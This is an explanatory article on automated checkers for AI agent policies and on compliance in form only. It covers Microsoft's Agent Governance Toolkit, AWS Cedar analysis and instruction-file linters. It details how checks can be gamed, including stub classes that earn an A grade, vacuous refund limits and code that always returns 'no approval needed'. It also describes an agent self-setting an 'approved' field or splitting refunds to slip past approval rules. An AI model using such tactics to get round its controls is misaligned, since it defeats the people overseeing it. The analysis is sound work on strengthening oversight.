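# Automated policy checkers for AI agents and compliance in form only

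## Policies for AI agents and the programs that check them

A policy checker is a program that reads the rules an organisation has written for an AI agent and reports defects, such as a vague rule, an empty required field, or two rules that contradict each other. The author then edits the policy until the checker reports no more defects. These edits can produce compliance in form only, where the reports are gone but the agent is as badly governed as before.

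There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features: an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Most agents now under discussion run on a large language model, which takes instructions in ordinary language and can call tools, meaning functions that read or change other systems. A shop's refund agent, for example, reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes money and, if so, calls a payment tool to send it.

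### The forms a policy takes

An agent policy is any text or set of machine-readable rules stating what an agent may, must or must not do. Often it is an instruction file in ordinary language, such as the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file that programmers who use coding agents keep in the project folder. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software around the model loads this file into the prompt at the start of each session and keeps it there. A customer-service agent's equivalent is its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any customer's message.

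*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split the agent instruction files of 64 popular software projects into 2,116 statements and classed 64% as policies, because they require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest describe the project. Most of the policies concern actions or file contents that a computer could observe, but 73.6% of these observable policies depend on facts outside the instruction file. For example, a program that reads only that file cannot tell which tests "run the full test suite before committing" refers to, or whether someone has given the approval that "do not update dependencies without approval" requires.

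Permission rules are enforced by software outside the agent, which intercepts each tool call, compares it with the rules, and allows or refuses it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes such a system, in which developers can write rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. A rule could forbid the refund tool for any amount above a fixed sum, however a customer worded the request. IMDA advises organisations to prefer such deterministic limits to instructions in a prompt. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule-based system, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because the software will also enforce a rule that is mistaken or lacks a necessary exception.

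Organisations also write documents about the agent, mainly for people to read. These record who approved its use, who supervises it and who handles the cases it hands over. In IMDA's example, senior leaders set the escalation process, while product teams build, test and monitor the agent. A single file can combine different forms of policy. For example, *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable document that contains both permission rules, each with the effect "allow", "deny" or "require_escalation", and administrative details such as a version number, a creation date and an owner.

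### Checking the policy and checking the agent

A policy checker tests the policy itself, while other programs test what the agent does. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) distinguishes static analysis, which examines prompts, tool descriptions and policies before the agent runs, from dynamic analysis, which monitors the run. Static analysis can reveal that a prompt tells the agent to issue refunds but none of its tools can report whether a returned item has arrived. In the paper's worked example of dynamic analysis, the agent tries to refund $127, and a monitor blocks the call because the record shows that the customer has not yet shipped the item back.

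An agent may ignore even a well-written policy. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) took instructions from real coding projects, used a language model to write a small test script for each, and ran the scripts on code changes that agents had made while the instructions were in force. Across 2,053 instructions, the mean compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. These figures are rough because the median instruction had only three relevant changes to test it on, and in a manual spot check about three in ten scripts did not faithfully implement their instruction. The split between always and never remained when the researchers excluded instructions with fewer than five relevant changes.

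The opposite failure is harder to notice. An agent can follow a useless policy to the letter, and a program that compares its actions with that policy will then report perfect compliance. Voria and colleagues found a related problem in their own scripts, 62.3% of which returned a pass on a code change that contained nothing for them to examine. They had to filter out such cases, in which the rule never applied, because counting them would have raised the compliance rate without evidence.

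### What a checker reads

Developers often call a policy checker a linter, after lint, a program that Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in 1978 to find suspicious passages in C code without running it. The linter *ailint-core 1.0.1* finds the agent instruction files in a project and tests them. It returns an error status when it finds violations, so that a team can halt a software build until someone deals with them. Some checks only warn, while others, called gates, can block a change or a release.

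A checker's findings depend on what it reads, and the shallowest checks read only format. Mavračić's validator confirms that a version number has three parts, that dates follow a standard pattern and that a policy does not expire before it takes effect. A presence check confirms that something exists, such as a field, a document or a software component, but does not test what it does. For instance, every Policy Card must have an owner, but the abridged schema in Mavračić's paper accepts any text in that field, so "xyz" would pass just as "Operations" does. Some products also give an overall grade. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, for example, lists "compliance grading" among the toolkit's functions.

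Checks on wording look for vague terms, missing examples or excessive length. Dos Santos and colleagues devised detectors for six "configuration smells", signs of a probable defect, and applied them to the instruction files of 100 popular projects. They found at least one smell in 91 of the files. Two detectors are simple counts. One flags a file of 200 lines or more as bloated, and the other flags a file with a single commit, meaning that nobody has changed it since its creation, as fossilised. For the other four, a language model compares the file with a written description of the defect. The model makes mistakes, and manual review upheld 16 of its 28 reports of conflicting instructions. The counts avoid such mistakes but are very easy to satisfy. Deleting a useful paragraph can bring a 205-line file under the limit, and a file is no longer flagged as fossilised after a new commit that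 changes one comma.

Logic checks treat the rules as formal statements and work out what follows from them. AWS's authoring tool looks for rules that permit too much or too little, or that contain a condition that can never be met. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls, compares each candidate rule with the published description of the tools. In its tests, this step repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline agent and 7 of 53 for a retail agent. The step doesn't check the rules against the written policy, so it would miss a rule that uses real tool names in a valid way but misstates the policy.

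A checker can also raise false alarms when it reads too little of an agent's code and configuration. *$\lambda_A$* (Liu, 2026) derived structural checks from a formal model of how agents run and used them in a linter, which classed 94.1% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub as incomplete. When the linter read the configuration file alone, only an estimated 54% of its reports were correct, because developers had often put the missing piece in the accompanying program code. On samples where it read both, 96% to 100% of its reports were correct.

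Behaviour checks run the agent on invented cases with the policy in force. Unlike a runtime monitor, they happen before release, and a bad result is a reason to change the policy. They also take the most work of any kind of check, since someone has to invent the cases and decide the right answer to each.

### Two ways to fix a refund policy

Suppose the refund agent's policy says "escalate unusual refunds", and the shop's largest order is $2,000. A checker reports three defects, called findings: "unusual" is vague, the rule has no owner, and no test covers it. These findings are fair. Barke and Murali include "underspecified escalation rules" among the faults that a static checker can flag, and an agent that has to guess what "unusual" means may treat customers inconsistently. The policy's author can respond in two ways.

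| Finding | Hollow fix | Substantive fix |
|---|---|---|
| "Unusual" is vague | Escalate refunds above $10,000 | Escalate refunds above $500, a sum that some refunds exceed every week |
| No owner | "Operations" | The supervisor who receives the escalations, by name |
| No test | A test that the rule appears in the file | A test that gives the agent a $600 request and a $50 request, and confirms that only the larger one reaches the supervisor |

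A checker that reads only format, wording and whether required items are present reports no problem after either fix. The fixes differ in whether they serve the intent of the rule or check, which is the result people introduced it to secure. A fix is substantive if it removes a finding by serving that intent, and hollow if it removes the finding without serving it, whether or not the author meant to evade anything.

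The shop's largest order is $2,000, so no refund can reach $10,000 and the new rule is vacuous, meaning that it never triggers in any realistic case. The shop may even be worse off than before, because the vague line gave the agent a reason to pass on a refund that looked odd, while the precise one implies that any refund under $10,000 is ordinary.

"Operations" is less obviously wrong. IMDA allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a department for accountability, and a department with a staffed inbox could handle escalations well. The entry is meaningless if nobody in Operations knows that the messages are coming, and a program that reads only the policy file cannot detect this.

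The substantive fix also has a gap. A customer's fifth refund in a month is unusual whatever the amount, but the $500 threshold lets it through if it is below $500. Whether that matters depends on what the shop meant by "unusual", which the file does not record. Whether a fix is hollow or substantive therefore depends on its setting, and the same $10,000 threshold might suit a car dealer.

An author might have entered the $10,000 figure for any of several reasons. One who finds escalations a nuisance could cheat by picking a number that no refund will ever reach. Another might copy the figure from a larger company's template, believing that the checker required a number and that any number would do. Management researchers use the term surrogation for this habit of treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. A third might get the finding an hour before a release that can't proceed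 until the check passes, type something that passes, and intend to return to it next week. All three leave the same text in the file, so the text is poor evidence of motive. The remedies differ, though. A clearer message from the checker would help the author who misunderstood, but it would not deter the one who wanted the escalations to stop.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A low number of findings may well indicate a careful policy when authors write without the checker in mind, but it indicates less once they edit to bring the number down. The law gives a reason to expect edits that satisfy the checker without improving the policy, but it does not predict how many there will be.

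### The evidence on how authors respond

No published study appears to have observed how authors respond to an agent-policy checker and classified their fixes as hollow or substantive. The surveys by Liu and by dos Santos and colleagues count defects at a single point in time, so they don't show what anyone did after seeing a report. Dos Santos and colleagues mention one project that proposed cutting its instruction file from 598 lines to 149, on the grounds that models work better with shorter files. The author of that proposal was pursuing the purpose behind a length limit, but there is no sign that a checker prompted the change.

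People seem to write rules that only look precise even when no program checks for precision. One anecdote comes from AgentLint's *The 33 Checks Every CLAUDE.md Should Pass*, where the linter's makers recall that their first nine checks missed "vague rules wearing the costume of specific rules" in the next thirty files they examined. They give no count, but many of the files came from open-source projects whose developers had probably never run the tool. A study that blamed every such rule on checkers would therefore overstate the checkers' effect.

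Firmer evidence comes from the documented logic of the checkers. If a field accepts any text, then "Operations" will pass, which anyone can confirm by trying it. This shows which hollow fixes are possible, but not how often policy writers make them. One audit of agent policies, *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), examined the written policies used in two sets of agent tests. It checked each clause for omissions, undefined boundaries, unclear combinations and unstated assumptions, then reviewed failed tasks to see whether a competent person could have defended the agent's decision. The audit studied ambiguity in the policies and did not observe people writing them under pressure from a checker.

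The remaining evidence comes from studies of how people respond to formal requirements, inspections and automated warnings in law, auditing and software development. Applying these findings to agent policies is an inference. It is strongest where the circumstances match: the author must pass a check before release, a trivial edit is enough to pass it, and nobody looks at the policy afterwards.

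## Checks on wording, required fields and installed parts

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes many format and presence checks, and its documentation explains how they work, sometimes down to the lines of code. The toolkit is free, open-source software that enforces rules on an agent's tool calls. Microsoft (2026) lists connections to several frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

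### Checks on files before release

*Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's open-source blog, describes the checks that the toolkit runs before an agent starts work. The earliest checks run on a developer's machine when the developer commits a changed file to the project's history. One of them compares each policy file with a schema, a formal description of what such a file must contain, to confirm that the required fields exist, the operators are valid and the structure is correct.

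A schema check can catch errors that people overlook. One of mosiddi's examples is a typo that "silently disables all deny rules", leaving the agent unprotected. The post doesn't give the typo, but suppose a developer writes "efect: deny" where the schema requires "effect: deny", and the software ignores any rule without an effect. Someone skimming the file could miss the typo, and nothing would crash, but a schema check would find the missing field immediately.

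The same slip in a value would probably get through. A rule that forbids a tool called "isue_refund" has every required field and a correct structure, so it satisfies the schema, but it never applies because the agent has no such tool. A stricter option also looks for conflicting rules, but it wouldn't catch this one, which contradicts no other rule. Renaming a failing file could also get it past the check, which examines only files with "polic" in their names and would skip one called "rules.yaml".

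Another check blocks code containing TODO, FIXME or HACK, which programmers use to mark unfinished work. It also blocks "raise NotImplementedError", a Python command that stops the program when it reaches a part nobody has written yet. The check covers program code rather than policy text, but that code often determines whether a policy has any effect. Suppose the function that decides whether a refund needs a supervisor's approval contains only the blocked command. A developer can pass the check by replacing the command with a line that always returns "no approval needed". The program, which would have stopped at the first refund, then pays every refund without a supervisor's approval.

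A third group of checks runs when a developer opens a pull request, a request to merge a change into the shared project. The toolkit's attestation action reads the developer's description of the pull request. By default it looks for seven sections: security, privacy, legal, responsible AI and accessibility reviews, release readiness, and the organisation's own launch requirements. Organisations can change this list and set a minimum length for the text. The action reports any missing sections and the number of checkboxes in each section it finds.

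A developer can satisfy the check by pasting in the description of the last approved change, including its ticked boxes, even if nobody has held a privacy review. The form may still help, because a false tick leaves a record under the developer's name, and some people who would quietly skip a review won't lie about it. mosiddi gives no figures on how developers behave.

Developers can avoid the checks on their own machines by not installing them or by editing files directly on GitHub's website. The toolkit therefore repeats several checks on the pull request and again when it builds the software. This catches people who skip the local checks, but it doesn't catch fixes that comply in form only, because a text that passes on a laptop will pass the same test on a server. Some of the later checks test something different. One is a simple behavioural test that evaluates a policy against a sample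 request and returns "allow" or "deny". Another is a security scan, which accepts a file of exemptions for findings that the team has acknowledged.

mosiddi recommends introducing the checks on developers' machines gradually. They only warn in the first week, block invalid policy files in the second and block every kind of violation in the third. This gives developers time to learn what the checks require.

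### The verifier and its letter grades

The toolkit also contains a verifier, which grades an installation from A to F. Microsoft's tutorial *Compliance Verification & Attestation* introduces it as a way to answer "Can you prove you're compliant?" The verifier covers ten risks, which the tutorial attributes to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. For each risk, Microsoft has chosen a module (a file of code) and a named component inside it. For example, the component for insufficient logging is AuditChain, and the one for unauthorised escalation is EscalationPolicy.

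In its basic mode, the verifier imports each module, which means that it loads the code. It then tests whether the module contains anything with the component's name, and marks the control as present or missing. The score is

coverage = floor(controls passed / total controls × 100)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. A score of 90% or more earns an A, 80% a B, 70% a C and 60% a D, and anything lower is an F. At no point does basic mode read the organisation's policy.

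The full version of the toolkit includes all the modules, so a developer can satisfy the check for a missing control by running the installation command and doing nothing else. Microsoft's example job for automated builds does little more than install the full toolkit and run the verifier. By the documented logic, the verifier should report ten controls out of ten even for a project with no agent policy.

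The grade is also lenient. With ten controls, an installation that lacks one of them scores 90% and gets an A, even if the missing part is the audit log. The same installation would fail the verifier's stricter overall result, which requires all ten, but the tutorial's sample deployment script uses the grade. The script halts on a D or an F. On a B or a C, it prints "review required", then prints "clear for deployment" without waiting for a review.

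Even a score of ten out of ten means less than it seems to, because the tutorial contains two different lists of risks under the same ten codes. In the list the verifier uses, the eighth risk is "Policy Bypass", and the matching component resolves conflicts between policies. In a later list, the eighth risk is "Cascading Agent Failures", and the remedy is a circuit breaker, which cuts off a failing service before it brings down others. Microsoft writes that the verifier maps directly to the later list and that a full score means every OWASP risk has a mitigation component "installed and importable", but none of the ten components is a circuit breaker.

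An organisation can also give the verifier controls of its own. The tutorial's example has two: data classification, with a component called DataClassifier, and detection of personal data, with one called PIIScanner. Suppose that nobody has written either of them. Both imports fail, coverage is floor(0/2 × 100) = 0%, and the grade is F. A developer then creates the two modules and puts an empty class, a code structure with nothing in it, in each. The second looks like this:

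```python
class PIIScanner:
    pass
```

Both modules now load and both names exist, so coverage is floor(2/2 × 100) = 100% and the grade is A. The software still classifies no data and detects no personal information. This result is inferred from the documented steps, not from a test run, but a different result is unlikely. Even the line "PIIScanner = None" should pass, since the verifier checks only whether the name exists.

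An import test can show within seconds that an update has removed a module or that an installation has failed halfway, which a team would want to know before an agent starts work. But it is misleading to present the result as a compliance grade, because it only means that the software is installed. The tutorial's "GDPR audit", named after the European data protection law, consists only of three of the ten import results.

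The verifier also issues a dated record with a hash, a short code computed from the record's contents. The hash changes if someone edits the record, so it can help expose later alterations, but it doesn't make the original test more thorough. Teams can display the score as a badge on a project's front page. The badge is an image whose web address contains the percentage, so an author could type in 100% without running the verifier.

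### Evidence from the running system

In evidence mode, the verifier also reads a file that the running system produced. This file records which policy files the system loaded, whether they contain deny rules or deny everything by default, which tools the agent has, where the audit log goes, the state of the agent's identity and the versions of the installed packages. A "strict" option makes verification fail when this evidence is missing or "weak", a word the tutorial doesn't define.

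The extra evidence addresses a failure that Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes. In its example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any policy files. The toolkit allows every action by default, while its dashboard shows the agent as "governed". Basic mode would give this system an A. Strict mode should reject it, because an accurate evidence file would show that it had loaded no policies. Microsoft credits outside security testers with identifying the risk. It advises teams to deny actions by default in production and says it is building an indicator that shows whether rules are in force, "not just import state".

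However, the deployment supplies the evidence about itself. The tutorial describes no step that compares the evidence file with the running system, so a developer could write the file by hand or copy it from another project. A developer could also comply in form only without falsifying anything, by loading a policy whose only rule forbids a tool that the agent doesn't have. The file would then accurately record a loaded policy and a deny rule. It is unclear whether strict mode would flag this evidence as weak.

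Two other checks in the tutorial also depend on whoever runs them. The integrity check compares hashes of 15 modules with a saved list to catch tampering, such as a change that makes the policy engine allow everything. If there is no saved list, the tutorial's end-to-end script makes one from the current code and records a pass, so deleting the list should turn a failure into a pass. The promotion check has nine gates that an agent must pass to reach "stable" status, including gates for test coverage and documentation. It takes the values for these gates from the program that calls it. The tutorial recommends drawing them from build and monitoring systems, but its end-to-end script hard-codes them, including 87.5% test coverage and "True" for the existence of documentation.

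### Later versions and Microsoft's disclaimers

The toolkit changes quickly. *Agent Governance*, its page on PyPI (the main public site for Python software), warns that it is a preview whose interfaces may change. Microsoft's *Releases* lists no change to the import test up to version 4.1.0 of 9 June 2026, though the notes are summaries and could omit a small change. Version 4.0.0, released on 1 June, moved the verifier into a different package and added an engine that replays test cases against a policy, but the notes don't connect this engine to the grade. In June, Microsoft's *Changelog* on the documentation site contained only the words "Documentation coming soon".

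Microsoft acknowledges the toolkit's limits elsewhere. mosiddi writes that the toolkit "does not guarantee compliance with any specific regulatory framework", and the page on known limitations says it is not a "turnkey compliance solution". Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026), which compares the toolkit with guidance from the US standards agency, opens by stating that it is an internal self-assessment, not a certification or an outside audit.

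That comparison is itself partly a presence check. It rates 12 of the framework's 19 subcategories as fully addressed, 7 as partially addressed and none as gaps, which the summary reports as "0 (0%)". A subcategory counts as a gap only if "no code or documentation" addresses it, so one relevant document can be enough to avoid the label. Workforce diversity and expertise, for example, is rated "partially addressed" because of a contributing guide, a code of conduct and two similar documents. Microsoft notes beside this rating that the toolkit cannot verify anyone's expertise.

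### Tests of wording

Wording checks examine the policy itself, which the verifier's basic mode never does. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 3,000 policies for a test of whether other models can identify the rules that a chatbot has broken. Three models reviewed the policies against a checklist, and each check needed the approval of at least two. For rules with exceptions and conditions, the checklist bars "fuzzy / subjective words" such as "inappropriate", "excessive" and "reasonable", and requires criteria on which two readers would agree. If a policy failed, the model that wrote it rewrote it using the feedback.

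Because readers must agree on what the wording means, this check is stricter than a list of banned words. "Reply promptly" contains none of the three listed words, but two readers could easily disagree about what it means. "Reply within 365 days" should pass because everyone can agree on its meaning, but it is useless to a customer.

A check on wording can accept a rule that is clear but unwise, such as an exception in one of SafePyramid's sample policies. The policy forbids a chatbot to provide a database design for storing personal recordings when the user wants to avoid consent checks. Under the exception, if the user attributes the request to a superior, such as a boss, the chatbot must provide the design and warn that the superior's authority needs independent legal verification. The exception is useful in SafePyramid, which tests whether models can follow such exceptions, but in a real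 policy it would let anyone get past the ban by mentioning a boss.

Human experts reviewed random samples of the cases and agreed with the models' validation more than 90% of the time. They checked whether the labels were correct and the rules unambiguous, but did not assess whether an organisation would be wise to adopt the rules.

Clear wording also does not ensure that a model will apply a rule correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested models on the policies with exceptions and conditions, which had passed the checklist and averaged 28.7 rules. When models had to read the whole policy at once, the most accurate, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set of broken rules in 35.3% of cases. This is a demanding measure, because there were about six broken rules per case and a single error counted as failure.

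Dos Santos and colleagues looked for configuration smells in coding agents' instruction files. To define the smells, they read 14 articles and guides, six of them from well-known companies such as Anthropic and GitHub, and grouped the bad practices these warned against. Anthropic, for instance, recommends the 200-line limit, saying that longer files "consume more context and reduce adherence". In January 2026 the researchers collected 39 AGENTS.md and 61 CLAUDE.md files from the most popular GitHub applications that had one. The table shows how many files each detector flagged and gives a hollow fix for each smell.

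| Smell | How the detector works | Files flagged | Hollow fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage: style rules that other tools already enforce | Language model | 62 | Move the rules to a second file and tell the agent to read it every time |
| Context bloat: an overlong file | 200 lines or more | 42 | Join short lines into long ones |
| Skill leakage: instructions for rare tasks | Language model | 35 | Delete the instructions, so that the agent lacks them when the task arises |
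| Conflicting instructions | Language model | 28 | Delete one of the two without finding out which is right |
| Init fossilization: a file unchanged since its creation | Only one commit | 24 | Add a blank line |
| Blind reference: a pointer to a document without an explanation | Language model | 16 | Add "contains useful information" |

Fixes that comply in form only are certain to pass the checks for bloat and fossilization, but they could fail the other checks, which use a language model. For example, "Contains useful information" might not pass as an explanation of a document's purpose.

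These figures include 24 reports that a researcher rejected on review. For example, 58 of the 62 reports of lint leakage were correct. The count of 91 files out of 100 with at least one smell may therefore be slightly too high. But the researchers do not describe any review of the files that the language model cleared, so the number of defects it missed is unknown.

The two counts are crude but informative. All 24 projects with an unchanged instruction file had kept changing their other files, and two had made more than 1,500 commits since creating it. Instructions left unchanged through that many commits are probably out of date. Length is also informative, since 81% of the files flagged for conflicting instructions were also flagged as bloated, 1.76 times the rate expected if the two smells were unrelated. Dos Santos and colleagues regard bloat as a result of other smells, such as skill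 leakage. Joining lines together brings a file under the limit without fixing those other smells.

One project in the sample, Google's adk-python, later made a substantive fix for lint leakage. Its developers moved their Python style guide out of AGENTS.md and into a skill file, which an agent loads only when needed. The hollow fix in the table removes the same lines from AGENTS.md, but the agent still has to read them in every session. A detector that looks only for style rules in AGENTS.md would pass both fixes.

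### A perfect score for an unusable website

Web developers have used automated checkers for much longer than writers of agent policies have, and one developer, Manuel Matuzović, has shown how large the gap between score and quality can be. He describes his experiment, which he first wrote up in 2019, in the talk *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, published by Conffab. Lighthouse, a testing tool in Google's Chrome browser, scores a page out of 100 for accessibility, meaning how well people with disabilities can use it. Matuzović started with a simple, accessible page and tried to exclude as many people as possible while keeping the score at 100.

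He began by hiding all the content from screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Lighthouse reduced the score to 95, because the hidden area contained links and form fields that a keyboard user could still reach. Guided by the error message, he replaced the link and the form fields with imitations that the tool didn't detect as interactive, and the score returned to 100. The page was still hidden from screen readers, and it was now harder to use with a keyboard as well.

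Matuzović then disabled the keyboard entirely, hid the mouse pointer and blocked clicks, all without losing a point. When he made the page almost transparent, the score fell to 94 for poor contrast between text and background. He then used a different command to produce the same transparency, and the score returned to 100. He reported this gap to the developers of axe-core, the testing engine that Lighthouse uses.

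Stricter tools did little better. Lighthouse applies only some of axe-core's rules. When Matuzović ran axe's own browser tool, it reported one problem, that the page had no way to skip repeated content. He added a "skip" link that led nowhere, and axe passed the page. WAVE, another checker, reported the link as broken. When he made the link point to itself, all three tools passed the page, although practically nobody could read or use it.

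Matuzović knew the tools well and was trying to defeat them, so his experiment shows that such a gap is possible but not how often ordinary developers produce one. He doesn't blame the tools, which he uses almost every day to catch simple mistakes. He thinks developers who get a perfect score should then start testing by hand with a keyboard and a screen reader, and if possible with real users.

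## What logical analysis proves about permission rules

Matuzović defeated the accessibility checkers by finding another way to write something they had flagged. That tactic fails against logical analysis, which determines what a rule allows however it is worded. AWS designed Cedar, the permission language that AgentCore uses to control agents' tool calls, so that programs could analyse it this way.

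### Permit rules, forbid rules and default denial

A Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid". It states who is making the request, which tool they want to use and through which system, and it can add conditions. According to AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, Cedar denies every request by default and allows one only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates this with two refund rules. One permits refunds below $500, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Cedar allows a $300 refund on an order from last week but denies the same refund on an order from last year. It also denies a $600 refund on last week's order because no rule permits it, even though none forbids it.

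The order of the rules in Cedar makes no difference. The language has no loops, and AWS notes that a standard rule depends only on the current request. These restrictions keep Cedar simple enough to translate into logic.

### Searching for a counterexample

Cedar Analysis, a free toolkit described in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, turns a set of rules into a formula that is true of exactly the requests they allow. It then passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions at once. Suppose a photo-sharing company wants to confirm that only a photo's owner can view it. The solver looks for a viewing request from anyone else that the rules allow. Any such request is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none can exist, the claim holds for every possible request.

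The solver can prove that no amount is both below 100 and above 200 without testing individual amounts, so it can cover far more requests than a set of test cases could. AWS has proved that the translation into formulas is correct, using the proof-checking language Lean. The analysis is therefore sound, meaning that any claim it confirms holds for all requests. AWS also calls it complete, meaning that when it reports a violation, at least one request violates the claim.

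AgentCore's policy feature, which AWS put on general release in March 2026, runs this analysis while developers write rules. A developer can describe a rule in English, and a language model drafts it in Cedar. AgentCore first compares the draft with a schema built from the descriptions of the tools. This step would catch the misspelt "isue_refund" that could get past Microsoft's schema check, because no tool has that name. The analysis then flags rules that allow too much, too little or nothing at all, as in these examples from AWS:

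| Rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Permit a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 units, or for fewer than 100, or the customer is Platinum | Every order qualifies |
| Permit refunds up to $1,000 to customers whose tier is Gold and Platinum | No customer has both tiers, and the author meant "or" |
| Permit Gold customers' refunds below $100, but forbid Gold and Platinum customers' refunds below $500 | The forbid rule cancels the permit |

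The analysis flags rules that allow or deny everything or nothing. PolicyLayer, which offers a tool for controlling agents' tool calls, lists these findings as ALLOW_ALL, ALLOW_NONE, DENY_ALL and DENY_NONE. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that when a developer adds a rule directly, AgentCore analyses it together with all the existing rules. In the strict mode, any finding stops the rule from taking effect, but AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* also describes a mode that creates the rule despite the findings.

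The toolkit can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and a developer adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, although adding a condition may seem to make the rule stricter. The analysis correctly reports that the new version is more permissive.

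### A limit that no refund reaches

The following example is an illustration, worked out from AWS's documentation and not run on the software. The shop's refund agent has one rule:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"processRefund", resource);
```

The rule has no conditions, so it allows every refund request, and AgentCore should flag it. The author then adds a limit:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"processRefund", resource)
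when { context.amount < 1000000000 };
```

The rule no longer allows every refund request, because it doesn't allow a refund of exactly one billion dollars. Cedar's whole numbers go up to about nine quintillion, so the analysis has to treat such a request as possible. AWS states that the analysis gives no false positives, so it can't keep reporting that the rule allows everything. But the shop's largest order is $2,000, so every real refund that passed before the edit still passes.

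A comparison of the two versions would even make the edit look like progress. It should classify the new rule as "less permissive", which is true, since the old one would have allowed a payment of a billion dollars. AWS's advice to write "when the amount is less than $10,000" instead of "when the amount is reasonable" doesn't help either, because a billion-dollar limit is just as precise.

An author can just as easily clear the opposite finding, that a rule allows nothing. The rule for customers who are both Gold and Platinum has this problem, but with "or the refund is exactly $1" added, it allows a $1 refund and the finding disappears.

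Nobody seems to have counted such edits, but there is some evidence that developers tolerate very broad rules. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) write in *IAM Policy Autopilot* that developers building applications on AWS often avoid choosing suitable permissions. Instead, they attach a policy that grants nearly everything, such as AdministratorAccess, and put off narrowing it "indefinitely". The paper is about permissions for ordinary applications, and most of the researchers work for AWS, which sees many such permissions. A developer with the same habit could get past AgentCore's strict mode just by putting a large number in the rule.

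### Stating what the policy must prevent

To catch the billion-dollar limit, someone has to state what the policy must prevent. Suppose the shop decides on "no refund above $200 without approval", and each request has a field called "approved", which is either true or false. The policy violates this property if some request satisfies all three of these conditions:

allowed **and** amount > 200 **and** not approved

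The solver would find a counterexample immediately, such as an unapproved refund of $201. The author then changes the rule's condition to "amount <= 200 || approved", where the two bars mean "or". A counterexample would now have to be a refund that is at most $200 or approved, and also above $200 and not approved. That is a contradiction, so the solver proves that the property holds for every request.

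*Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes checks of this kind that AWS already offers for its cloud accounts. One fails a developer's policy if it allows anything beyond a reference policy, which sets the most that anyone may grant. Another fails a policy that grants any action on a list of sensitive actions. Both check the stated property thoroughly but check nothing else. In AWS's sample set-up, the reference policy rules out only the transfer of certain privileged roles, and the list contains only the deletion of database tables. A policy that lets an application delete a company's file storage should therefore pass both checks.

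AWS can supply some of this judgement for its own services. According to AWS's *ValidatePolicyFinding*, Access Analyzer also warns about access that AWS considers overly permissive. But AWS has no basis for deciding how large a refund a shop should pay without approval, and a solver can't derive the $200 limit from the rules. If the person who must pass the check also chooses the property, they can pass by choosing one too weak to be useful, such as "no refund above one billion dollars without approval".

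How much a proof guarantees also depends on where the values in a request come from. AWS points out that a customer's tier comes from a login token, which the language model can't alter, while the model writes the inputs to a tool. If "approved" is one of those inputs, an agent can enter "true" and pay out $1,500 without asking anyone. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the value of the field, not whether a supervisor approved the payment. An agent could also pay $950 as five refunds of $190, none of which needs approval.

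AWS has a second language, Dogwood, that can address both problems. Its rules can require an earlier approval in the same session or keep a running total under a limit. But InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support these conditions, so the tools can't prove properties of a policy set that uses them. A team may have to choose between a rule that checks for an actual approval and a rule it can analyse.

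### Requirements that hold for a trivial reason

Engineers who verify computer chips have long dealt with a similar problem. They use model checking, in which a program tests whether a model of the design meets a formal requirement in every possible run. A typical requirement is that every request eventually gets a response. If a design error stops the chip from ever issuing a request, no request goes unanswered, so the design meets the requirement in what engineers call a vacuous pass.

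A vacuity test changes part of the requirement and checks the design again. For example, it might replace "eventually gets a response" with a condition that can never be true. A chip that issues any request must fail the altered requirement. If the chip still passes, the original result did not depend on responses.

Ilan Beer and colleagues, who published an efficient version of the test in 1997, reported that typically 20% of requirements passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes this figure. The figure summarises one team's experience with hardware, so it isn't an estimate for agent policies. Beer and colleagues also said that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem, but Ben-David and Kupferman later wrote in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find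 some vacuity reports highly informative and others meaningless.

The same test works on the refund property. A policy that permits refunds up to $200 and nothing more satisfies "no refund above $200 without approval". It also satisfies the property with "without approval" deleted, so its first pass didn't depend on approvals, and a customer who is owed $300 can't get it even if a supervisor agrees. The policy with the condition "amount <= 200 || approved" fails the altered property because it allows an approved refund of $300, so its original pass was not vacuous. The shop may want the stricter policy, but the test shows that this policy has no working approval route.

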